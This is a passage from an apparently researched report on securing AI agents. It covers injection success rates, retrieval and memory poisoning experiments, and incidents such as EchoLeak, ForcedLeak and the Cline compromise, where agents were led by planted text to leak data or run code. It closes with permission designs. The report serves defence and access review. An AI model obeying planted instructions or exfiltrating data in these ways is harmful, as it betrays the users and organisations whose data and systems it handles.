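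Real attempts aren't independent, so 39% may be too high or too low. It will be too high if some situations are easy to attack and others nearly impossible, because repeated attempts at the nearly impossible ones add little. The results for Opus 4.5 fit this pattern. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the benchmark rates were 33.6% and 63%. In the January 2025 hijacking tests, 25 repetitions raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts with a 57% chance each would almost certainly have succeeded at least once.

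Uneven risk can make leaks less likely but more numerous when they happen. Suppose one hostile message in a hundred works 10% of the time and the others never work, so the average $p$ is again 0.1%. If somebody sends the support agent 500 copies of one message, the chance of at least one leak is only about 1%, compared with 39% if every message had a 0.1% chance of working. But if the message is one that works, the company should expect around 50 leaks.

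The figure of 39% will be too low if attackers learn from failure. An attacker who has 1,000 different messages, exactly one of which works, has a 39% chance of success within 500 attempts if they choose at random each time and may repeat failed messages. If they never repeat a failed message, the chance rises to 50%, and an attacker who can tell why a message failed will do better still.

Attackers can also practise on somebody else's agent. The 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 that carried over to other models often worked on the first attempt. When Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded on Claude and GPT models and reran each on the same model, at least half succeeded again. For an attacker with a message that has already worked, the relevant $p$ is closer to 50% than to 0.1%.

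The formula is still a useful reminder that a low success rate per attempt does not necessarily mean a low risk per year. To forecast its risk, a company would need to know how many hostile documents reach its agent and how effective they are, and an injection test measures neither.

### What a test can add to the review file

For the support agent, the review file might record that an adaptive attacker who knew the agent's tools made 2,000 attempts through the ticket queue and got the agent to send out customer records in 12 of them. It might also record that the agent completed 94% of its ordinary tasks during the attacks. The file should identify the model version, standing instructions, safeguards and content sources used in the test, because the results of the experiments above changed with each of these.

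A reviewer who saw 12 leaks in 2,000 attempts would have a concrete reason to refuse the agent permission to email arbitrary addresses, even though the agent uses that permission every day.

The evidence goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on 9 November, just under ten weeks later. A company that reviews its agents every quarter and always uses the newest model could easily have test results on file for an older model than the one it is running.

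A newer model isn't necessarily safer in every respect. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark but scored between two older models on coding and computer-use safety tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, concludes that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic reported this only quietly. Both accounts could be right, since they may weigh different tests, and a company can find out whether its own agent is safer only by testing it again. Benchmarks also change. Anthropic assessed Sonnet 5 partly on a new injection benchmark, so its results may not be comparable with older ones.

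A model's reasoning setting can affect how often attacks succeed. Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had worked in the competition against Kimi K2, and 35% succeeded with extended reasoning off, compared with 30% with it on.

A test also goes out of date when an agent gets new content sources. Muse Glimmer followed the same fixed message in 3.0% of runs on the AgentDojo tasks and 17.0% on the AgentDyn tasks, with the same model and surrounding software. A company that tested its support agent on tickets therefore knows little about how it will handle web pages or supplier catalogues. Connecting the agent to the web would add an entitlement that the next reviewer could notice. But if a colleague loads supplier catalogues into the retrieval store that the agent already searches, the permission list stays the same, and nobody will repeat the test unless the company also tracks what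 goes into the store.

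## Experiments with false or planted documents in retrieval stores

In the earlier example of retrieval poisoning, the support agent quoted an invented refund rule from planted tickets. It was doing its job, which is to read tickets and email the customers who write in. A conscientious employee who read the same tickets might well have done the same.

In most experiments with injected instructions, a program could check whether the agent had done something its user never asked for. A false statement leaves no such action to detect, and screening the text doesn't help much either. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added 360 false statements to an agent's stored conversations, such as one that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when the true number was 20. The screening software had caught 83% of injected instructions in a separate test, but it rejected none of these statements. Karunanidhi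 argues that better software would have the same problem, because it could identify the wrong number only if it already had the right one.

### Two conditions for a successful attack

For retrieval poisoning to work, the search has to retrieve the planted document, and the document has to change the answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out these conditions and ran the experiment on which much later work builds. Let $Q$ be a question, $R$ the false answer that the attacker wants, $D$ the original documents in the store and $\Gamma$ the planted ones. The system gives the model the $k$ texts that score highest for $Q$, written $\mathcal{E}_k(Q; D \cup \Gamma)$. A planted text $P$ should then satisfy

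$$P \in \mathcal{E}_k(Q; D \cup \Gamma) \quad \text{and} \quad M(Q, P) = R,$$

where $M(Q, P)$ is the model's answer when $P$ is the only text it receives.

Zou and colleagues used three public sets of questions, with stores of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. They picked 100 questions from each set, chose a false answer to each question, and planted five short texts per question in the store. A system using Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Systems using other models of the time, including GPT-4, gave the false answers almost as often.

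Both conditions proved necessary. On the smallest store, the search almost always found texts that merely resembled the question, but these produced the false answer only 3% of the time. Texts that stated the false answer, with nothing added to help the search find them, produced it 69% of the time. Planted instructions to give the false answer were less effective on this store, succeeding 62% of the time.

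The attacker in this experiment knew each question word for word and could add texts to the store, but could not read the store, query the language model or examine the search software. Zou and colleagues suggest that an outsider could add texts by editing Wikipedia or publishing web pages, and that an insider could add them to a company's private store.

The conditions also favored the attacker because the system retrieved five texts per question, so five planted texts could fill the whole context. With the smallest store, planted texts made up 96% of what the model received, so it seldom received a true document that contradicted them.

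An attacker can often get a planted document retrieved without knowing the exact question. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured only whether planted documents reach the top ten search results. When five documents written for a question made up about 0.1% of the store, at least one reached the top ten for every question in one collection, and for 82% to 91% of questions in another, depending on the search method. For long questions, documents with only two randomly chosen words from the question reached the top ten 40% of the time, and four words raised this to 90%.

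Planted documents are also retrieved for some questions that their author did not have in mind. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a test of stores that take in new documents continuously, they were retrieved for 75% to 100% of the questions they were written for, 12% to 38% of other questions on the same topic, and none of 40 unrelated questions. A tester who checks the support agent with random questions could therefore easily miss a false refund rule.

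### Competing documents and re-ranking

A store's size gives little protection by itself, since PoisonedRAG worked on a store of 8.8 million texts. Having other documents that answer the same question correctly helps much more. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on two of the original stores, then added more true documents to them. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 11% on one store and from 81% to 20% on the other.

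A better attack recovered much of this loss. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes attacks that plant one text per question. When Zhang and colleagues tried them on the enlarged stores, one version still succeeded about half the time. A company's own facts are probably easier targets than general knowledge, because thousands of documents may repeat a well-known fact, while only one states the company's refund policy.

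A false document can mislead a model even when it is retrieved alongside true ones. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), one false passage among three made GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 more likely to abandon answers they had got right. Newer models are also susceptible. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested GPT-5 and two other models on health questions, and all three agreed with the medical evidence least often when they received a document written to mislead.

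Many systems also split each document into passages and use a second model, called a re-ranker, to read the best matches more closely and keep only a few. The early experiments left out these steps. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that they cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 84–93% to 12–17%. Splitting had scattered the misleading material, and re-rankers give higher scores to passages that answer the question on their own.

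Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for systems with these steps, and it succeeded 89% to 96% of the time. Their attacker could practise on publicly available models similar to the victim's re-ranker, a plausible assumption because many companies use such models. Four published defences reduced the success rate only to between 65% and 86%.

In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, He (2026) planted false values, such as a wrong width for an escape stair, in a store of UK building guidance that people rely on for safety. The study fixed its hypotheses and thresholds before the first attack. With five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 of 150 questions (22%). The planted passages usually appeared beside true ones in the context, which may explain why the rate was so much lower than in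 2024.

Even so, the 22% success rate understates the damage. He counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave the false value and omitted the true one, but about 60% of the answers to attacked questions omitted the true value. He also planted three notices of invented 2026 amendments. The system repeated them in all 18 test answers, often quoting the correct value and then explaining that the amendment had replaced it. Automatic scoring marked many of these answers as correct because they contained the right number, although a builder following them would have used the wrong one.

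When He asked the model to rate its confidence in its answers from 1 to 5, 91% of the answers it rated 5 were correct with a clean store, but only 62% were correct with a poisoned one. A person who approves the agent's confident answers and checks only the doubtful ones would miss many errors.

### Memories that affect later sessions

Some agents keep a long-term memory, a retrieval store where they save notes for later sessions. Anyone whose text such an agent reads may influence what it saves. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, a stranger with no account on the system would have the authority to change the agent's memory without having permission to do so.

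In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. In each of 3,240 test cases, the agent carried out an ordinary task that involved a document, email or web page with planted content. They then checked whether the content had entered the agent's memory. If it had, they started a new session with a related request and checked whether the memory affected the agent's response.

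| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Planted content entered memory | 34% | 67% |
| It then affected a later session | 17% of those cases | 65% of those cases |
| Both happened, averaged over types of attack | about 5% | about 43% |

The agents' designs explain much of the difference. HERMES saves notes more readily and loads its saved memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. The features that help HERMES remember a user's preferences also make it easier to poison.

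Some of the planted texts contained an instruction to remember something, while others only stated a plausible fact. In one example, a network guide states that users should re-enter their passwords at a certain address, and the agent saves this as company policy. OpenClaw saved such facts in 8% of cases and HERMES in 65%. The best of four detectors for injected instructions caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable signs, such as an explicit command, but only 43% of those without. Dash and colleagues tested a single model, and for emails and web pages they gave the agent the text directly, so the rates may be quite different for other agents.

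Karunanidhi added 360 false statements to the memory, three for each of 120 questions. They made up 1.2% of the memory and cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%. The attack was deliberately weak. An AI model wrote the statements in a single pass without testing whether the search would find them, but a false statement was still the top search result for every question.

Existing memories offer some protection against poisoning, as true documents do. According to *MemoryDojo* (2026), poisoning still works on memories that already hold a long conversation history, but it is less effective because the false entries compete with the existing ones. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), an attack on a memory with six correct entries succeeded 6% of the time when GPT-4o-mini received three memories per request, and 38% when it received ten. Giving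 a model more memories can thus make an attack more likely to succeed, because more of them can be false.

### What filtering by source costs

Software that can't recognise a false statement from its wording can still consider its source, but not every defence named for provenance does this. The "provenance-aware" software in *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) scores sentences by their content and rewrites the suspicious ones. On 122 tasks with disguised instructions in professional documents, it reduced the attack success rate from 25.4% to 15.6%, but this reduction was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of defences tested. The share of useful work also fell, from 91.8% to 86.9%. The software is designed to preserve every fact it extracts from a document, so a planted false claim would survive the rewriting.

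Karunanidhi tested filtering by source more directly, on a memory product that his own company develops. The product gives each memory $m$ a score that depends mainly on its similarity to the question $q$ and on how far the company trusts the channel it came from:

$$\text{score}(m) = w_s \cdot \text{sim}(q, m) + w_t \cdot \tau(m) + \dots$$

The trust value $\tau$ is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages. Other things being equal, a trusted memory therefore ranks above an untrusted one unless the untrusted one is more similar to the question by at least $0.7\,w_t / w_s$. With the product's original weights this margin was 0.175, but the false statements were more similar to the question by 0.32, so the defence had almost no effect. Karunanidhi then raised the margin to 0.544.

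| What the memory contained | Correct answers without filtering | With the original weights | With more weight on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements from untrusted channels | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| The same, plus many harmless texts from untrusted channels | 31.7% | not tested | 70.0% |
| No false statements, but the true evidence came from an untrusted channel | 85.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

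The 70.0% overstates how well the filter worked, since it also removed harmless texts unrelated to the questions. As the last row shows, the search did not return the true evidence for any of the 120 questions, and the agent almost always replied that it didn't know. This is safer than a wrong answer, but an attacker who only wanted to make the memory useless would have succeeded. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the context may come from untrusted channels, but has not tested this.

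One experiment used a list of approved documents, with a digital fingerprint of each, to discard passages from any other document. This cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 15.7% to 2.3%, with no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. However, a variant of the filter that used a different search path reduced accuracy by 32 percentage points. A separate defence, which withheld any answer it could not confirm from the cited sources, refused 72% of the attacked questions and reduced accuracy on the others from 90% to 15%. Its attack success rate was low, at 4.6%, largely because it withheld answers.

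He's list also did not cover the system's summaries of topics in its store, which mixed text from approved and unapproved documents without recording the source. Some planted content reached the model through these summaries, as did a genuine 2026 amendment that He deliberately left off the list. The system answered 17 of 20 questions about the amendment correctly, compared with 3 when the amendment was absent from the store. If the filter had covered the summaries, the score would presumably have fallen to about 3 until somebody approved the amendment. He recommends checking documents before they enter the store, which would keep unapproved text out of the summaries, but the company would then have to approve genuine changes promptly.

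Filtering by wording can harm search quality too. Sung and colleagues tried rejecting documents that repeated too many of the question's words. Their strictest useful setting against partial copies kept nearly all planted documents out of the top ten, but it removed so much legitimate evidence that a standard score for search quality fell by more than three quarters.

### Reviewing who can write to each source

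The support agent's entitlements define what it may read, but its risk also depends on who may write to those sources. One recommendation is to treat the right to add documents as a privileged role, which would make it an entitlement that an access review can check. A reviewer could then go through the agent's sources as well as its permissions.

| Source | Who can write to it | Approval before the agent uses it | Version and expiry |
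|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | Two policy managers | The manager who did not write the change approves it | Version 7, expires in June |
| Old tickets | Any customer, and support staff | None | Each ticket expires after two years |
| Agent's memory | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads | None | Each note expires after 90 days |
| Web pages | Anyone | None | They can change at any time |

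With this list, a reviewer could see that any customer can add to a source the agent quotes refund rules from. Without changing the agent's permission to read tickets, the company could have it take rules only from the refund policy and use old tickets only to see what customers had complained about.

An outdated policy can mislead an agent as effectively as a planted one, so versions and expiry dates matter even without an attacker. In an experiment in *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), the search found all the applicable policy texts but did not establish which records were in force. He's system made a similar mistake with genuine documents when it presented as current a rule that had not yet taken effect. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proposes that software accept a new memory only if its owner, scope and lifetime, among other things, meet the company's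 rules.

Most companies would need extra software to produce such a list. *ContextNest* (2026) points out that a standard retrieval index doesn't guarantee a record of where each passage came from or which version the system used. Permissions on individual documents are more common, and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes systems that set them by role for both reading and writing. But a low-privilege user may still be allowed to write to a document the agent reads, as every customer can by filing a ticket.

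Approval steps depend on careful and honest reviewers. *Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE* (2026) describes a check that blocks safety-critical entries in an engineering store unless their origin is fully documented. The check would still admit an entry that a reviewer had approved without reading it properly, or one that several people had falsified together. Judging whether a refund rule is correct probably takes longer than judging whether an employee needs a permission, so a company that sends every new document to a busy manager may get the same careless approvals as in its access reviews.

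An access review works for a policy folder but fails for the open web, because nobody can list everyone who writes web pages, and a page can change between the review and the moment the agent reads it. A company could allow only certain sites, but some of the most useful ones accept text from the public. An earlier study cited by Zou and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. A company could instead keep checked copies of the pages it needs, but these would lack the latest information, which is often why the agent searches the web.

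## Incidents and production reports

In the experiments, researchers planted the hostile text and usually built the agent's environment too. Cases from products in daily use involve permissions that organisations set up for real work. Most published cases are demonstrations, in which researchers attack a product to prove it has a flaw and the vendor then fixes it. A few are attacks on real users, and some are failures with no attacker.

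We can judge how much access reviews could have helped by imagining a perfect one the day before each case. It would remove every permission the agent doesn't need and keep the rest.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files, internal websites and Teams chats. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could make Copilot send them confidential information from its context by emailing instructions to an employee. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The flaw, called EchoLeak, is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

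*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports that the attack got past four protections: a filter for injected instructions, the removal of links to outside sites, a browser rule about where images may come from, and Copilot's practice of naming its sources. The failure to name sources matters for later investigations because the employee would have seen an answer that didn't mention the hostile email.

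The information left when the employee's browser automatically requested an image through a Microsoft service that the browser rule allowed, so Copilot didn't need permission to send email. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, Copilot had the authority to send data to a stranger but not the permission, so a list of its permissions would not have revealed the danger.

Aim's researchers told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, before the public announcement on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia writes that Microsoft has confirmed no customers were harmed. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, also reports no attacks outside the research, but it cites Aim for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

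A perfect access review would have reduced the possible damage. The reviewer would have removed the employee's access to any old project folder she no longer needed, so Copilot could not have leaked its contents. But she would still have needed her mailbox and current documents, and Copilot has to read those to be useful.

Aim's accounts disagree about whether organisations using Copilot could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a page from the same research team, says that Copilot's default configuration was at fault and that organisations could have set Copilot to ignore email from outside. The second account is more convincing because it names a specific setting. If it is right, a reviewer who checked Copilot's content sources as well as its permissions could have stopped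 the attack, though Copilot could then not have helped with emails from the organisation's customers.

### ForcedLeak and a second flaw in public forms

Salesforce's Agentforce is a platform for building agents that work with customer records. Many companies that use it have a web form where potential customers leave their details and describe what they want. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers at Noma Security found a stranger could put instructions in that description. When an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent would also follow the stranger's instructions, look up confidential data about other potential customers and send it out. Noma called the flaw ForcedLeak, and it received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

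The case closely resembles that of the support agent and the hostile ticket. Salesforce's agent had to read the form and the customer data to do its work. Salesforce restricted where data could go, but its list of trusted web domains included an expired one that anyone could buy for as little as $5.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce acknowledged it three days later and introduced its main repair on 8 September, according to the news site Salesforce Ben. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and began blocking agents from sending output to addresses not on a trusted list. The company describes this block as a control on data leaving "after a successful prompt injection". The repair therefore doesn't depend on the model recognising hostile instructions, which makes it more reliable than another filter would have been.

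Even a perfect review of the agent's account would have changed nothing, because the agent needed its permissions. A review that also checked who owned each trusted domain would have exposed the expired one, much as access reviews expose a departed employee's login. Removing that domain would have blocked the route Noma used to send data out. An even better safeguard would have been to let the agent read only the enquiry it was processing, which held little worth stealing because the attacker had written it.

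The best-documented later flaws of 2026 followed the same pattern. In April, researchers at Capsule Security found that attackers could extract corporate data through public forms from both Agentforce and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Microsoft and Salesforce repaired the flaws, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Agentforce's new flaw came seven months after the ForcedLeak repair. Even a perfect, recent review would have kept the agent's permission to read form submissions, because companies connect public forms to agents for that purpose. The review could only have reduced the other data the agent could access.

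### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source programming assistant with over five million installations. In December 2025 its developers added an agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, that read and answered every new problem report on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report. Security researcher Adnan Khan discovered that text in a report's title could get the agent to run a stranger's code, as he describes in *Clinejection*.

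The agent's GitHub permissions only let it read the project's code and write to the problem reports, and it had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. However, it could run commands, and it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the automated job that built Cline's nightly test versions. That job had publishing credentials. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms that an attacker who controlled the agent could have tampered with the cache and taken over the nightly job.

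| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw, and neither this report nor three follow-ups gets a substantive reply |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly jobs fail in a way that suggests somebody has tampered with the cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes, but deletes the wrong credential for npm, the service that distributes its command-line tool |
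| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials, and he informs Cline |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all earlier credentials |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Somebody uses the surviving credential to publish an unauthorised version |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a corrected version, and revokes the right credential that day |

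In this attack, users who installed the unauthorised version also got OpenClaw, an AI agent they had not asked for. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and its background service didn't start (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). But the attacker could have used the same credential to deliver malware to everyone who updated.

The attacker probably got in through the agent. Khan calls this the most obvious path but could not confirm it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a later reconstruction, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test before he published it and used the same flaw to steal the credentials.

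A perfect access review would have helped more here than in the other attacks, if it had looked beyond the GitHub permissions. An agent that sorts problem reports has no obvious need to run commands or edit files, and Khan recommends removing both abilities. If a reviewer had treated each tool as an entitlement and removed these two, the agent could not have run the stranger's code. The shared cache is harder to catch in a review. GitHub gives every automated job in a project access to the cache, even a job that never uses it, so neither the agent's permissions list nor the nightly job's showed the connection between them.

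A review on 16 February, the day before the unauthorised release, could still have prevented it by finding the surviving credential. Cline's staff had checked npm's page for managing the organisation's credentials, but it showed none active because the surviving one didn't appear there. They had also compared all 41 npm versions from the period of exposure with the source code and found nothing wrong. This was good evidence about past releases, but it did not show that the credential no longer worked. Khan notes that Cline advertised its SOC 2 compliance at the time.

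An automated monitor at the security company StepSecurity detected that someone had published the new version manually, without the signed record that links legitimate versions to Cline's source code. This was 14 minutes after publication, based on the times in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline now publishes through GitHub with such a record, according to GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). Plate advises developers to disable the older kind of credential as well, since signed releases offer little protection if somebody can still publish without a signature.

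Other projects use agents in the same way. In a June report on the GitHub tool that Cline had used, Microsoft (2026) warned that a machine running such an agent in an automated job may also receive cloud credentials, publishing credentials and keys for outside services. Developers designed these jobs for fixed tasks, such as running tests. A reviewer who lists only the agent's GitHub permissions would miss the other credentials and keys on the machine.

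### Identity checks for a consumer credit product

Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe a system they deployed to verify the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product. One agent coordinated several others, which checked identity documents, fetched credit bureau data, worked out which payment policy applied and decided whether an applicant needed extra verification.

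The earlier process, partly manual and partly rule-based, handled about 100 cases a day with a median time of two to three days. With the agents, about four in five cases finished the same day. The rest went to human reviewers and took up to a week, so some applicants may have waited longer than before.

Guda and colleagues are unusually frank about what went wrong.

| Problem | How it came to light | What a perfect access review would have changed |
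|---|---|---|
| Service accounts had far more access than the agents needed | Access reviews | It would have removed the excess |
| Agents applied a superseded policy | Internal audit | Nothing |
| Logs of tool calls did not identify the case | Internal audit | Nothing |
| About one in nine applicants could not use the system | Observation in production | Nothing |

The access reviews worked as intended and found service-account permissions that no role justified. The institution had given its agents broad accounts because its access software defined roles for employees with job duties and could not limit a credential to one agent's task. No agent had misused the extra access, but auditors treated it as a control failure. Before a reviewer could remove it, somebody would have had to write down what each agent had to do.

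The superseded policy did the most damage. The compliance team had dropped the extra verification for applicants above a certain credit score. An automated feed delivered the new policy, but the agents kept retrieving the old one and requiring extra verification from those applicants. Neither the agents nor the monitoring detected the error. The agents had permission to read the policy store and used it for its intended purpose, so there was nothing for an access review to correct.

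Guda and colleagues contradict themselves about the cause. In their section on negative results, they blame a step in which a person had to approve each new policy before agents could use it, and nobody had yet approved this one. In an earlier section, they write that the company added this step afterwards to fix the problem. If the step was already in place, a safeguard against bad documents caused the failure. If it was added later, the fix could allow the same failure whenever an approval is slow. Under either account, it makes sense for software to send the affected cases to a person when a newer policy is waiting for approval, as they propose.

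The logging problem arose because each tool recorded its calls without identifying the applicant. US law requires lenders to give accurate reasons when they refuse credit, so the institution had to be able to trace each decision. The engineers added a case number to every tool call, which required changing and retesting every tool. The missing information would also have hindered an access reviewer trying to find out why an agent had used a permission.

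The excluded applicants had only one working contact channel, usually because they had lost access to an old email address, and the system required two to confirm their identity. Guda and colleagues considered a separate route for these people but abandoned it because they judged a single channel too insecure for a credit product and a recovery process too expensive. This problem has little to do with agents, but it shows that a system can follow its permissions exactly and still fail many of the people it should serve.

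### Proving that a case followed the rules

After these failures, Guda and colleagues drew up five conditions that every case should meet. They represent a case as a chain of recorded events. For every tool call $e$, the capability the agent used must be one that its role and workflow allow:

$$\text{cap}(e) \in \text{Allowed}(\text{role}(e), \text{wf}(e)).$$

For every policy lookup $e$ at time $t(e)$, the policy version $p(e)$ must be approved and in force:

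$$\text{approved}(p(e)) \wedge \text{effective}(p(e), t(e)).$$

Under the other conditions, every event must carry the case number, the model must receive only selected fields without personal information, and the records must be enough to reconstruct the decision. Guda and colleagues prove that their checking procedure labels a case "complete" exactly when all five conditions hold, and otherwise sends it to a person.

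The proof is less impressive than it sounds, since the procedure consists largely of checking those conditions. It also assumes that every tool call passes through the enforcement point and that the lists of allowed capabilities and approved policies are correct. An access review can help check the lists, but the procedure would not catch a wrong entry in either one. Guda and colleagues count the superseded policy as a breach of the second condition, yet the procedure would have detected it only if someone had recorded that the old version was no longer in force.

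They acknowledge that the conditions don't cover an agent using an allowed capability for the wrong purpose, which is what happened with the hostile ticket. Their agents were less exposed to hostile text than the support agent because the model received only fields that other software had extracted from applicants' documents, but those fields could still contain false values. If a false value made the agent depart from policy, auditors could detect this by comparing the recorded reasons with the policy, but the records would look normal if the agent applied the policy correctly to the false value.

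All of this comes from employees of a consulting firm describing their own deployment. They do not name the institution and cannot release its records. They also don't say how many permissions were excessive, how many customers went through needless checks, or for how long. Their published software runs on invented data and is not the system they describe. Still, their reports of failures are probably more reliable than their claims about speed, because people have little reason to invent embarrassing failures.

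### Injected instructions on the public web

Searching live websites is one way to find out how much hostile text an agent is likely to meet, which demonstrations don't show. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for such attacks. These findings establish that attackers are trying, but not how often they succeed.

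To estimate its own risk, a company would need three numbers: how many pages its agent opens ($N$), the share of those pages that are hostile ($h$), and the share of hostile pages whose instructions the agent follows ($p$). The expected number of successful attacks is then

$$N \cdot h \cdot p.$$

Suppose an agent opens 50,000 pages between two access reviews, one page in 10,000 is hostile, and the agent follows the instructions on 2% of hostile pages. On average, it would open five hostile pages per review period and follow the instructions on one every ten periods.

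Injection tests give a rough idea of $p$, and the company can count $N$. A scan of the web could estimate $h$ for an average page, but that estimate could be much too low for the pages agents open, because an attacker who wants payments will put the text where agents with access to money are likely to look. A scan also can't reach private inboxes or the entries that strangers submit through a company's forms, which were the sources in EchoLeak and ForcedLeak.

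A perfect access review would greatly reduce the risk from the sites that Zscaler found. An agent that only compares prices doesn't need permission to make payments, and without that permission it can't send money, however persuasive the hidden text is. An agent that buys things does need it, so the company would have to restrict the recipients and amounts instead.

Some planted text is dangerous because it sits where an agent looks for instructions. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes attacks through AGENTS.md, a file that programmers use to give coding agents standing instructions. An agent is right to follow this file if its owner wrote it. As with a retrieval store, the company would need to control who can create or change the file.

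### What incident collections miss

Public incident collections give a skewed picture of how many incidents a better access review could have prevented.

The AI Incident Database normally accepts only incidents that someone has already reported elsewhere, except for variants, which are close copies of a known case. The Cline attack qualified because it happened in public, in an open-source project, after a researcher had published the flaw. A bank whose internal agent leaked a customer's file might tell only its regulator. The failures that Guda and colleagues describe involved no attacker, and outsiders would probably never have heard of them if the system's builders had not written about them.

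A lack of incident reports is weak evidence that an attack never happened, especially if the attack leaves few traces, because organisations can't report incidents they don't notice. EchoLeak could keep the hostile email out of Copilot's list of sources, and in the Palo Alto Networks survey two in five organisations could not reconstruct what an agent had done.

Incident collections can also make demonstrations look like real attacks. The OECD's entry on the April 2026 flaws has a headline about data leaks, but its text describes vulnerabilities that researchers found. AI software wrote the summary. Someone counting headlines would record two more leaks without evidence that anyone lost data.

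Public attention also goes to products that researchers can test. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One of the targets was Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, which any researcher can try. Agents that companies build for internal use rarely get such scrutiny, so their absence from the collections isn't evidence that they are safer.

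The number of reports listed for an incident can also overstate how many independent investigations there were. The database lists five reports for Cline, but two are Cline's own statements and a third is Khan's article.

Software vulnerability registers have a different gap, because they are organised by product. The GCVE database entry for EchoLeak names Microsoft 365 Copilot but gives no version number, so customers can't use it to work out when their own Copilot was vulnerable. A company's decision to let an internal agent read a public form would not normally get an entry at all, because the fault lies in how the company set up the product.

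Even the better entries lack details an access reviewer would want. The database's entry on Cline gives the date, the parties and the software, and explains how the attacker probably got in, but it doesn't list the agent's permissions or the date they were last reviewed.

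## Tests of permission rules that take account of where data came from

In EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, the agents needed the permissions that the attackers exploited, so a reviewer could not have removed those permissions. Part of the difficulty is that a single permission covers many actions. The support agent's permission to send email, for example, allows it to send both the corrected invoice and the leaked data, so a reviewer has to approve both or neither.

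Several research groups have built permission systems with rules that are narrower than entitlements and can separate legitimate use from misuse. If these rules work, approving them would rule out much more misuse than approving an entitlement does.

### Three ways to narrow a permission

A task-scoped permission lasts for one task and covers only what that task needs. Until the task ends, the support agent would have access to the ticket, the record of the customer who filed it, and email. It could not open other customers' records, but it could still email this customer's record to a stranger.

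A rule on arguments, the values an agent supplies in a tool call, would stop that email by requiring the recipient's address to match the one in the customer's record.

Such a rule works well if somebody knows the right value in advance, but often nobody does. In the earlier refund dispute, a $1,200 cap on refunds would allow both the $899.99 in the order record and the $1,074.99 in the buyer's evidence.

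Data labels can distinguish two refund amounts by where they came from. Software outside the model labels each value with its source when the value arrives, and copies the label to anything the agent derives from it. A rule can then require the refund amount to come from the order record, whatever the amount is.

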